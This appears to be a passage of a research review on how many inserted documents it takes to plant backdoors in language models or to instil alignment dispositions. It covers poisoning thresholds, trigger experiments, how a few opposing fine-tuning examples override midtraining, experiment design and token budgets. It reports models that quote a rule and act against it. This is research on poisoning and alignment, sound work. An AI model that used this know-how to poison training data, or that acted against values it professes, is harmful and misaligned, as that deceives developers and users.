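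I think whether later training removes a behaviour depends mostly on the kind of behaviour. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes. A behaviour tied to a specific cue may rarely come up in clean fine-tuning data, so little in that data corrects it. Larger models may also distinguish the cue from other situations better, which would protect the planted behaviour while the same fine-tuning removed a general preference. This remains a hypothesis, because nobody has tested both kinds of behaviour with the same pretraining and post-training. The model sizes tested also barely overlap, so the trend might instead reverse at around a billion parameters.

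### How a few examples can override midtraining

Dispositions from alignment documents have to survive similar pressure. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this in an invented world where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who always choose the cheapest crew. After midtraining on one set, mixed half and half with ordinary text, each model was instruction-tuned and then trained on 8,192 examples of the task. The charter and the lowest price led to the same choice in every example, so either motive fit the data. The team then tested the models on cases where the two conflicted.

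GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter in 90% of these cases after 190 million midtraining tokens. A control model, midtrained on unrelated text, did so in 37%. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 task examples with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. That reduced the first model's rate to 13% and the control's to 5%.

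| Model | Midtraining tokens | Followed the charter, no opposing examples | Followed the charter, 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 1 million | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 50 million | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 5 million | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 190 million | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% |
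| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% |

A larger dose made the two Gemma models follow the charter more often when nothing opposed it, but gave almost no protection against the opposing examples. Even with a dose of a billion tokens, the rate of following the charter was only 17% after training on those examples. The 164 opposing examples were each between 300 and 1,200 tokens long, so they contained at most about 200,000 tokens in total.

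The 2% figure understates how strong the opposing examples were. The other 98% fitted both motives, so they gave the model no evidence about what to do when the two conflict. The opposing examples made up 100% of the task examples that gave such evidence. They also came last, in the exact format of the test. By the share rule, this is a large dose, so the result is less surprising than the thousand-to-one ratio in tokens suggests. The result is still bad news for developers, who can't easily check every post-training example for a motive it rewards by accident.

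The override was weaker in the other direction. GLM-4.5-Air midtrained on the price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time, and training on 164 examples favouring the charter reduced this to 46%. After training on the same examples, the control model chose the cheapest crew only 9% of the time. The effect of midtraining can therefore partly persist through later training, at least in this case.

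Midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the later examples never demonstrated. The team left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the task examples, which otherwise consistently favoured the charter. On cases that depended on the missing clauses, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with charter midtraining and 19% without it. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. Much of midtraining's effect came from worked examples in the documents. In a separate test on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, with task examples that fitted both motives, documents with worked examples raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while the same number of tokens without them raised it only to 37%.

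Reinforcement learning weakened the effect as well. The team rewarded a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model for correct choices on cases where both motives led to the same choice. Afterwards, charter midtraining made a difference of only 8 points when the model answered without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and chose the cheapest crew anyway. Finding the lowest price is simpler than applying seven clauses, so a reward that doesn't distinguish between the motives may favour the easier one.

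Questions about the charter would not have revealed any of this. The GLM-4.5-Air models trained with and without the opposing examples answered questions about its clauses equally well, and their answers favored following rules over making money about equally often. Baines and colleagues trained most conditions only once and used much shorter instruction tuning than production models get, so their exact percentages may not carry over to a real assistant. But a developer who tests only a model's answers about its values could miss the same failure.

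Other studies found that trained behaviour persisted more. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), it survived further training better after midtraining than after alignment fine-tuning alone. Mixing in text the model had produced also helped. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites earlier work that found it harder to remove pretraining behaviours through post-training than the reverse.

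The type of later training doesn't by itself determine how much of an effect is removed. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, across four models. Reinforcement learning changed the models' existing alignment behaviour much less. In the trading task, however, reinforcement learning nearly erased the effect of midtraining. The four models had already been instruction-tuned, and the rewards were for unrelated skills, whereas in the trading task the reward applied to the decisions that the midtraining documents were meant to influence.

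The alignment documents of Tice and colleagues kept much of their effect through about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and a further round of preference training. Both stages included safety examples that supported the same good behavior, so the experiment tested whether the effect lasts when later training agrees with the documents. Nobody has yet repeated it with a small share of examples that reward the opposite behavior.

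## Designing small experiments that can tell the two units apart

The dose exponent for alignment documents is still unknown, and the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues covered only a fourfold range of corpus sizes for any one model. Experiments on small models can fill this gap by crossing several document counts with several corpus sizes at one model size, then repeating the grid at a second.

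### The grid

Suppose 300 documents are just enough to teach a behaviour to a model with 500 million parameters when the corpus has 10 billion tokens. A team trains copies of that model on corpora of 10, 40 and 160 billion tokens, with 100, 400, 1,600 or 6,400 inserted documents. The table shows which hypotheses predict that the model will learn the behaviour in each run.

| Inserted documents | 10 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens | 160 billion tokens |
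|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| 400 | Both | Constant count only | Constant count only |
| 1,600 | Both | Both | Constant count only |
| 6,400 | Both | Both | Both |

If the behaviour requires a constant number of documents, the border between failure and success is a horizontal line between 100 and 400 documents. If it requires a constant fraction of the corpus, the border runs diagonally, because the threshold rises to 1,200 and then 4,800 documents as the corpus grows. The two hypotheses predict different results in only three of the twelve cells, all of which combine a fairly low count with a larger corpus.

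The larger corpora should be bigger samples of the same text, so that any text opposing the behaviour grows along with them.

Repeating the grid on the same three corpora with a 2-billion-parameter model gives γ, the exponent that relates the threshold to model size. It also tests whether tokens per parameter matter more than total tokens. The smaller model has 20 and 80 tokens per parameter on the two smaller corpora, and the larger model has the same ratios on the two larger ones. If only the ratio matters, the thresholds in these matching runs should be equal, and α should equal γ.

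Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. With three random seeds per cell, both grids together would need about 3.8 × 10²² operations. That is less than the combined compute of two of the nine 13-billion-parameter runs in the 250-document study.

### Estimating the dose exponent

Counts that differ by a factor of four are enough to tell α = 0 from α = 1, but too coarse for values in between. Once the coarse grid has located the threshold, the team can add counts close to it and interpolate to find the dose that gives a fixed effect, such as 50% attack success. With thresholds N₁ and N₂ at corpus sizes D₁ and D₂,

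α = log(N₂/N₁) ÷ log(D₂/D₁)

Suppose the thresholds are 300 documents at 10 billion tokens and 330 at 40 billion. Then α is log 1.1 ÷ log 4, or about 0.07. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is 375 times larger than one of 40 billion, so the formula predicts a threshold of 330 × 375^0.07, or about 500 documents. If the true α is 0.3, the predicted threshold, still starting from 330, is about 1,950.

A few noisy runs could easily fail to distinguish these two values. With an α of 0.3, the threshold at 40 billion tokens would have been about 455 documents instead of 330. The next table assumes that each threshold has a standard error of 15% and that the errors are independent.

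| Corpora compared | 95% margin on α | 95% margin on the prediction for 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 40 billion tokens | ±0.30 | A factor of 7.4 either way |
| 10 and 160 billion tokens | ±0.15 | A factor of 2.5 |
| 10 and 640 billion tokens | ±0.10 | A factor of 1.8 |

In the first row, the prediction is 500 documents, but the true number could be anywhere from about 70 to 3,700. To match the second row's precision with only the two smaller corpora, the team would have to more than halve the error in each threshold, which takes about five times as many runs. Using a wider range of corpus sizes is usually the better choice.

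These margins also assume that α is the same at every corpus size. It may well rise with corpus size, so the experiment needs a third corpus size. If α is 0.05 between 10 and 40 billion tokens and 0.3 between 40 and 160 billion, no single power law describes the data, and a prediction for 15 trillion tokens would probably be too low.

A joint fit uses every run instead of only the interpolated thresholds. For N documents, D corpus tokens and M parameters,

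log-odds of success = k × (log N − α log D + γ log M − c)

Here k measures how sharply success rises with dose, and c sets the overall level. Fitting the equation separately to each model size shows whether α changes with model size.

### Confounds and their controls

**Number of steps.** At a fixed batch size, a corpus four times as large also means four times as many training steps. To separate corpus size from step count, the team can add steps without new clean text by training on the 10-billion-token corpus four times over, with the same inserted documents spread across all four passes. Clarke and colleagues ran a related check in their bird-name experiment. With 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples, Gemma 3 showed the 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With the same total number of examples and steps but only 100 poisoned examples, the rate was 7.7%, so long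 training alone could not explain the effect.

**Inserted examples per batch.** Enlarging the batch along with the corpus would keep the number of steps constant, but it would also put more inserted documents into each update. That matters because the density of poison within a batch changed how many examples the German-switching backdoor needed. The simplest control is to use one batch size throughout and report the average number of inserted documents per batch. With batches of 500,000 tokens, 400 inserted documents in the smallest corpus average one every 50 steps, and 6,400 average about one every three steps.

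**Learning-rate schedule and placement.** If the team stretches the learning-rate schedule to fit each corpus and scatters the documents at random, the documents get the same average learning rate in every run. In the Llama fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues, a steadily falling rate gave similar results to a constant one when the poison was scattered. When all the poison came at the end, the falling rate made the attack much less successful.

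Even when the documents are scattered through the corpus, the last one tends to come further from the end of a larger run, because the gaps between documents are larger. With 400 documents, the average gap is 25 million tokens in the smallest corpus and 400 million in the largest. The team can reduce this difference by stopping insertion at the same distance from the end of every run, for instance a billion tokens.

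With a constant learning rate, one run can cover several corpus sizes, because each checkpoint can be treated as a complete run on a smaller corpus. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (Shukor, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) used this method to find the best proportions of different text sources. When the work was repeated with a conventional falling rate, the best proportions of four sources changed by at most two percentage points. In a dose experiment, a run that inserts documents at a steady rate would cover one diagonal of the grid. Nobody has tested whether the final fall in the learning rate affects planted behaviours as little as it affected those proportions.

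A team can raise the document count by writing new documents or by copying old ones, and the two are not always equivalent. Each inserted document should therefore appear equally often in every cell, ideally once.

**Saturated measures.** A score near its ceiling or floor hardly changes with dose, so every corpus seems to need the same amount. The target effect should lie in the middle of the range, and a continuous measure, such as the probability of the planted answer, is better than a pass-or-fail score. The model also has to be large enough to learn the behaviour. When Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of a corpus with mathematical reasoning problems, only their models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve such problems, so an experiment on a smaller model would have had no threshold to measure.

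Near a threshold, runs with identical settings but different random seeds can give very different results. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists in three separate sets of runs. Each run's highest rate of German answers averaged 21% in one set, 10% in another and 3% in the third. In the set that averaged 10%, one run reached 30% and the other two stayed at zero. If a dose works in half of all runs, three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time, which makes the threshold look sharper than it is. Extra seeds are therefore most useful near the threshold. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, they used three runs instead of two at most of the doses where results varied.

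### Many doses in one training run

Most of the grid's compute goes to training a new model for each cell. Bordt and Pawelczyk avoided this by putting ten separate experiments, including the contamination test, into a single run of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. The experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens. On 10,000 held-out benchmark questions, the model scored 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments. A single run could likewise include twenty triggers with different document counts and fill a whole column of the grid.

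However, the experiments might affect one another. To check, the researchers resumed training from a checkpoint, replaced about 1% of the data with text from one experiment, and measured the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interactions among their own experiments, though the test did not suit one of the ten. They did find links between standard benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

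Twenty versions of the same backdoor are more likely to interact than ten unrelated experiments, because the model might learn that any strange string comes before gibberish. Some triggers can also be harder to learn than others. Clarke and colleagues trained one model to answer each of five user names in a different language. It learned all five when the names were typical of the languages, such as Pierre for French, but only German and French with common American names. If each trigger always had the same count, such differences would look like effects of dose, so the team should change which trigger gets which count from one seed to the next.

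Bordt and Pawelczyk also tried adjusting the dose during training. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm measured the probability the model assigned to some invented facts, then raised or lowered the frequency of those facts so that the probability followed a target. By the end, the model could answer 25% of questions about them. With a constant target, this method could measure the dose needed to maintain a behaviour. Once the model reached the target, the algorithm could almost stop inserting documents if exposures have a lasting effect, but would have to keep inserting them as a constant fraction of the training data if clean text keeps erasing the effect.

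### Continuing from a released checkpoint

Continued pretraining takes much less compute than training from scratch, but researchers can vary only the new stage, because the earlier clean data is fixed. A fraction then means little unless they name the corpus in the denominator. Suppose a checkpoint has already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and a team inserts 250 documents of 1,680 tokens into a new stage of 10 billion. The dose is 0.0042% of the new stage but only about 0.00001% of all the text the model has trained on. Extending the new stage to 40 billion tokens quadruples the first denominator and increases the second by less than 1%. The resulting α describes only the new stage, so researchers can't use it to infer what happens when the whole corpus grows.

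That is the right exponent for a developer who plans to add documents during midtraining, and a resumed run is a small version of the real procedure. Resumed runs are also suitable for comparing kinds of documents or measuring how fast a behaviour fades once insertion stops. To find out whether earlier clean training protects a model, researchers can start from several checkpoints and put each through the same new training stage, as in the Pythia tests.

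A resumed run is a poor substitute for a full run when the documents would be spread through pretraining from the beginning. The checkpoint has already learned most of its general features, and earlier text has shaped its behaviour on contested subjects. The new stage may also be too short for forgetting to matter. If a model retains text for roughly 100 training tokens per parameter, as the contamination experiments very loosely suggest, a 1-billion-parameter model needs a new stage well over 100 billion tokens long. With only a few billion tokens, the result will tend to favour a constant count even if a full run would not.

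In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues loaded the optimiser's saved state along with the parameters and kept the original batch size. Many released checkpoints come from the end of training, when the learning rate is close to zero. Raising the rate again may disturb what the model has learned, so an earlier checkpoint is a better starting point.

The team hoped that these experiments would also show whether resumed training approximates training from scratch well. But they used the German-switching backdoor in the resumed runs and the gibberish backdoor in the runs from scratch, so the two sets of thresholds aren't directly comparable. Running even a few cells of the grid both ways, with the same documents, would test this better.

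### Whether data mixtures transfer from small models

Developers already extrapolate from small runs when they choose a data mixture, the proportions of web text, code, books and other sources in a corpus. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) describes a typical method, RegMix, which trains a small model on each of many random mixtures and fits a regression to predict which mixture is best. Using that mixture for a large model assumes that good mixtures at small scale remain good at large scale. Each source's fraction stays the same, while its token count grows with the corpus.

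Results from small models often carry over to larger ones. Shukor and colleagues fitted formulas to text models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4 to 46 billion tokens. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 billion tokens. One formula implies that the best mixture is the same at every scale, and its average error ranged from 0.3% to 4.5% across seven text sources. A more flexible formula, in which the best mixture changes with scale, was more accurate for only two of the seven. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also beat a manually tuned one at 16 billion parameters. In *MixMin* (2025), mixtures found with 160-million-parameter models lowered the target loss of larger models in every case and raised accuracy in most.

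Other results are less encouraging. *AutoScale* (2024) found that mixtures can lose their advantage at larger scales. *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) compared 55 mixtures on models with 70 to 510 million parameters. How well these models predicted the mixtures' ranking at 1 billion parameters depended on which loss the researchers measured. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) offer a theoretical reason why the best mixture changes with scale, similar to the knapsack argument about facts. They propose that specialised skills from different sources compete for a model's limited capacity, so the best mixture depends on how much capacity the model has.

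Small trials can give the wrong mixture for a full run if they repeat the data fewer times. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, mixed ordinary web text with WikiText, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles with about 117 million tokens. For a 1.17-billion-parameter model trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture for predicting new Wikipedia text was 15% WikiText, or about five passes through it. Trials with a sixteenth of the tokens favoured 100% WikiText, which was 85 percentage points too high. Using WikiText alone meant two passes through it in the trials but would have meant 32 in the full run.

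When the team also cut WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that each article appeared as often as in the full run, the error fell to 10 points. When they used medical abstracts instead of WikiText, the same correction reduced the error from 70 points to 15. Extrapolating a trend from several trial lengths also worked, without matching repeats. Using two lengths took 19% of the full run's token budget and gave an error of 9 points, while using four took 94% and gave an error of 1.4 points. These were single runs, but the differences are far larger than the variation the team found between seeds.

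Matching the repeats made the prediction worse for the smallest model (30 million parameters), raising the error on WikiText from 25 points to 55. This model did best with about 24 passes in the full run, and Zhou and colleagues explain that the reduced dataset left it too little distinct text to learn from. The amount of distinct text can therefore matter even when the fraction and the number of repeats are right.

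The same problem arises for a developer with a limited stock of alignment documents, because

fraction × corpus tokens = distinct documents × repeats × tokens per document

A smaller trial with documents of the same length can't keep the corpus fraction, the number of distinct documents and the number of repeats all the same. A single small trial can't show the developer which of them is safe to change.

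Mixture studies are also only weak evidence about small doses. In Shukor and colleagues' experiments, each source made up at least about 10% of the training data, compared with 1% for typical alignment documents and far less for a backdoor. These studies are also mostly designed to find the mixture with the lowest loss, rather than to measure how much text it takes to produce a particular behaviour.

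Training small models at a very low learning rate can make them better guides to larger models, but it could bias a dose experiment. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, ranked 23 versions of a training corpus with 125-million-parameter models and compared the ranking with that of carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. The two rankings disagreed badly at a standard learning rate, but their correlation was above 0.95 at a very low one. In the one-variable illustration of learning and forgetting, however, lowering the learning rate reduces ηhT, which moves training towards the regime where only the count matters. A team that used such a low rate to estimate α could therefore find a constant count simply because its models had barely begun to forget.

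## Setting a token budget for alignment documents

Nobody has measured α for a broad disposition, but developers who want alignment documents in their next model still have to choose a dose. Tice and colleagues provide the most useful pilot, with 5.5 billion tokens of alignment documents in a run of about 550 billion. Suppose a developer wants the same effect from a run of 15 trillion tokens, about 27 times as long:

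dose = 5.5 billion × (15 trillion ÷ 550 billion)^α

| Exponent | Alignment tokens | Fraction of the corpus | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (constant count) | 5.5 billion | 0.037% | 7.4 million |
| α = 0.5 | 29 billion | 0.19% | 39 million |
| α = 1 (constant fraction) | 150 billion | 1% | 203 million |

The last column assumes 740 tokens per document, as in the pilot. The formula leaves out model size, so it overestimates the dose larger models need if they learn more from each document. A developer shouldn't count on needing a smaller dose, because the settings that worked for O'Brien and colleagues at 120 billion parameters had mixed results at 550 billion.

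The starting dose matters as much as the exponent. Tice and colleagues did not look for the smallest dose that works when spread over a whole run. If 1 billion tokens would have worked as well as 5.5 billion, the constant-fraction budget drops from 150 billion tokens to 27 billion. Each of their full runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. Repeating only the midtraining stage, which uses about a tenth of the tokens, should take roughly 2,000, so a developer can try several smaller doses at that stage.

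### What the documents cost

Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens to generate documents with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using the discounted batch rates for jobs that can wait. In late 2026, OpenAI lists the same price for a billion output tokens from GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. Google charges $1,875 for Gemini 3.8 Flash at its batch rate. The table covers output tokens only.

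| Model that writes the documents | 5.5 billion tokens | 29 billion | 150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $2,800 | $14,000 | $75,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, batch rate | $10,000 | $54,000 | $280,000 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $55,000 | $290,000 | $1.5 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | $275,000 | $1.4 million | $7.5 million |

In real projects, the final text is only part of the cost. Suppose each document takes a 1,000-token prompt, as many tokens of reasoning as of text, and a second pass to rewrite it. With Luna, the cost per document rises from $0.00037 to about $0.0014, and 150 billion tokens cost about $280,000. Baines and colleagues used a pipeline of this kind, in which one model planned the documents, several models wrote and edited them, and the planning model reviewed the results.

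These estimates go out of date within months. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists Luna's output price as $6 per million tokens in June and its successor's as $0.50 in September. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* gives the July price, $1.20. Writing 150 billion tokens would have cost $900,000 in June, $180,000 in July and $75,000 in September. Prices can also rise. Google plans to double its rates for Gemini 3.8 Flash in January 2027.

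Training on the documents may cost more than writing them. If the target model has 100 billion parameters and trains as efficiently as the pilot, training on 150 billion extra tokens would take about 79,000 H100-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $160,000, or 1% of the cost of the whole run.

Text is cheap enough that some of the money may be better spent on quality. The $75,000 that buys 150 billion tokens from Luna buys 7.5 billion from Sol, still more than the pilot's dose. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped one rewriting step, their chat dataset lost most of its effect, and no larger dose is known to make up for that kind of loss.

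### Counting against text about AI

Which end of the range to choose depends first on how much ordinary text opposes the behaviour. Almost none contradicts a rule for an assistant with an invented name, so a dose near 5.5 billion tokens is a reasonable guess. More text opposes accepting shutdown, because fiction is full of AI systems that refuse it. Most of the 15 trillion tokens in the corpus are irrelevant to behaviour like this, so the dose is better measured as a fraction of the text about AI.

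In the pilot, a keyword filter flagged about 50 billion tokens as related to AI, or nine for every alignment token. The dose formula works equally well with these tokens in place of corpus tokens. It gives the same answers as before if the target corpus has the same composition, and different ones if it doesn't:

| AI-related text in the 15-trillion-token corpus | Flagged tokens | Dose at α = 0.5 | Dose at α = 1 |
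|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportion as in the pilot | 1.4 trillion | 29 billion | 150 billion |
| Twice the proportion | 2.8 trillion | 41 billion | 300 billion |
| Half the proportion | 0.7 trillion | 20 billion | 75 billion |
| Same proportion, then 90% filtered out | 0.14 trillion | 9 billion | 15 billion |

The second row may be closest to a current web crawl. The pilot's web corpus, DCLM, came out in 2024, so it contains nothing written about AI since then. None of the studies covered here measures how much text about AI has been added to the web in that time. The newer text would raise the budget only to the extent that it shows AI systems behaving differently from the alignment documents.

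The saving in the last row is mostly theoretical. In the pilot, filtering added little or no benefit to alignment documents after post-training, and Tice and colleagues consider their keyword filter unsuitable for production runs because it removes so much harmless text.

The filter's breadth also makes it a poor measure of competing text. Suppose only one in a hundred flagged tokens comes from text that shows an AI system making the kind of choice the documents describe. The target corpus then contains about 14 billion tokens of competing text. A dose of 5.5 billion tokens would make up 29% of all relevant text, 29 billion would make up 68%, and 150 billion would make up 92%. Under the same assumption, the pilot's share was also 92%, which may be far more than it needed. A developer satisfied with a 50% share would need only about 14 billion tokens.

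A developer could estimate this number by having a model classify 10,000 flagged documents according to whether an AI system faces such a choice. If one in a hundred documents qualifies, the sample will contain about 100 of them, enough to measure the proportion to within about 20%. At 1,000 tokens per document, having Luna read all 10,000 would cost about a dollar.

### Breadth and distinct documents

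The pilot used about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 situations, or 2 million tokens per situation. Tice and colleagues drew all the situations from 136 essays, transcripts and other texts on AI safety. To reach 150 billion tokens, a developer could write 76,000 documents for each of these situations, or keep 2,800 per situation and find 73,000 situations. The second plan is harder but more likely to teach a broad disposition.

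More tokens can't make up for situations missing from the training data. Baines and colleagues invented a dialect of Python with eight unusual rules and described them all in midtraining documents. They then fine-tuned models on code that used only four of the rules. During fine-tuning, models of every size came to use the other four less, although the larger models had received larger midtraining doses. In their trading task, midtraining helped less on two charter clauses when general descriptions replaced worked examples of those clauses. A token budget should therefore go first to worked examples of every kind of behaviour that matters, and only then to more documents about any one of them.

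Some goals may not be achievable at any dose in this range. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial and sports advice, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated conversations too. The model trained with 5.5 billion alignment tokens was as susceptible to this effect as the others.

Nobody has measured when new synthetic documents stop being usefully different from the old ones. A developer can test this by training one pilot model on all the documents once and another on a quarter of them four times. If the two score about the same after post-training, the developer could write 29 billion tokens and repeat them five times instead of writing 150 billion. The main reason to do so would be a shortage of ideas, since writing the documents costs little.

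### A late stage of one trillion tokens

Putting the documents into a late stage means setting the budget against a smaller corpus. Suppose the last trillion tokens of the target run form a midtraining stage. The budget could then start from either the pilot's midtraining-only version or its full run.

| Pilot | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining only: 0.5 billion tokens in 50 billion | 0.5 billion | 2.2 billion | 10 billion |
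| Full run: 5.5 billion tokens in 550 billion | 5.5 billion | 7.4 billion | 10 billion |

The top row is the closer match in design. The bottom row suits a developer who wants the larger effect that the full dose had after post-training, though nobody has shown that 5.5 billion tokens in a late stage would produce it. Either way, the upper limit is 10 billion tokens, or about 14 million documents. Those documents would cost $5,000 from Luna or $100,000 from Sol, so uncertainty about α hardly matters for the writing budget.

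Keeping the fraction constant makes no sense when the original stage was very short. The pilot's extra final stage was half alignment documents, and using that fraction in a trillion-token stage would take 500 billion tokens of them. The sensible way to reuse this result is to copy the short stage and test whether its effect survives a production model's longer post-training.

A late stage is also easier to repeat if the dose turns out wrong. The main argument for adding some documents earlier is Minder and colleagues' finding that only early insertion improved choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. A developer who cares about such cases could spread part of the budget through pretraining and keep up to 10 billion tokens for the end.

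### Too little or too much

If the dose is too small, the developer ends up with a model that lacks the intended disposition, perhaps after months of training, even though the documents may have cost only a few thousand dollars. A late training stage can partly correct this.

Too large a dose costs money and may make the model less capable. The average drop of at most 4 points that Tice and colleagues report across seven benchmarks hides larger losses on individual tests:

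| Benchmark (% correct after post-training) | No alignment documents | Full run, 5.5 billion | Midtraining only, 0.5 billion | Extra final stage, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
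| PopQA (obscure facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The full dose lowered scores by 11 points on two of the benchmarks. The average drop is closer to 4.6 points than 4 when calculated from the individual scores instead of the rounded averages. Most developers would consider that a large loss.

The number of tokens probably doesn't explain these losses. The full dose was eleven times as large as the late ones, but its average loss was only about twice as large, and the late doses did more damage on MMLU. Lost web text can't be the main cause, because the pretraining documents were added to the usual 500 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues suggest that DCLM's developers had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so any addition would lower the scores. Part of the loss may also be noise, since they had one run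 per condition, and filtering out AI-related text without adding alignment documents lowered the average by 1.4 points. The pilot's fraction of 1% is the same as in the 150-billion-token budget, so these scores are a warning about that budget in particular and only weak evidence about a fraction of 0.19%.

If capability tests show no loss, the case for the larger dose is strong. Under the earlier assumptions, going from 29 billion to 150 billion tokens adds about $190,000 ($60,000 for writing with Luna and $130,000 for training). If the extra tokens have a one-in-ten chance of turning a failed intervention into a successful one, they are worth buying when success is worth more than about $1.9 million. For comparison, the whole run would cost about $16 million in computing alone.

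However, larger doses don't always help. In the dose sweep by O'Brien and colleagues, 1.8 billion tokens worked worse than 300 million. Their documents described bad behaviour to confine it, so documents that dwell on what the AI system refrained from doing may carry a similar risk.

### A recommended procedure

The following steps are a recommendation based on limited evidence. Most of the experiments behind them were single runs, and none used a corpus close to 15 trillion tokens.

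1. **Report the dose in three units.** For the pilot, these are 5.5 billion tokens in about 7.5 million documents (the count), 1% of a 550-billion-token run (the fraction) and about 10% of AI-related text as flagged by a broad keyword filter (the share within the context). The report should also give the training stage, the number of repeats and the method used to identify relevant text. Without these, nobody can tell which unit stayed constant between two experiments.

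2. **Check that the documents are worth a budget at all.** O'Brien and colleagues compared their 300 million tokens of midtraining documents with ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs none. The prompts reduced risky advice more and broader misbehaviour about equally. The developer should run the cheapest post-training alternative alongside the pilot.

3. **Find the smallest dose that works, at two corpus sizes or more.** The model has to be large enough to respond. Baines and colleagues saw no effect in a model with 4 billion parameters at any dose up to 50 million tokens, although larger models in the same family did respond. Comparing the smallest effective doses at one model size then gives an estimate of α.

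4. **Budget for the upper plausible exponent.** If the estimate is 0.3 with a margin of 0.3 either way, the central figure for the 15-trillion-token run is 15 billion tokens and the upper one is 40 billion. The developer should plan for 40 billion, about 0.27% of the corpus, provided a pilot at that fraction shows no serious loss on individual benchmarks. With no estimate of α, the upper figure is 150 billion for the full run or 10 billion for the late stage, and the late stage is the safer place to start.

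5. **Measure the effect after post-training.** The pilot should go through the same kinds of post-training as the final model, including some examples that reward the opposite behaviour by accident. Harmless further training is too easy a test. The pilot's misalignment rates hardly moved during another 730 million tokens of fine-tuning on Python code and multiple-choice questions, whereas 164 opposing examples overrode midtraining in the trading task. If a larger dose doesn't improve the result under that pressure, the developer should correct the post-training data before buying more documents.
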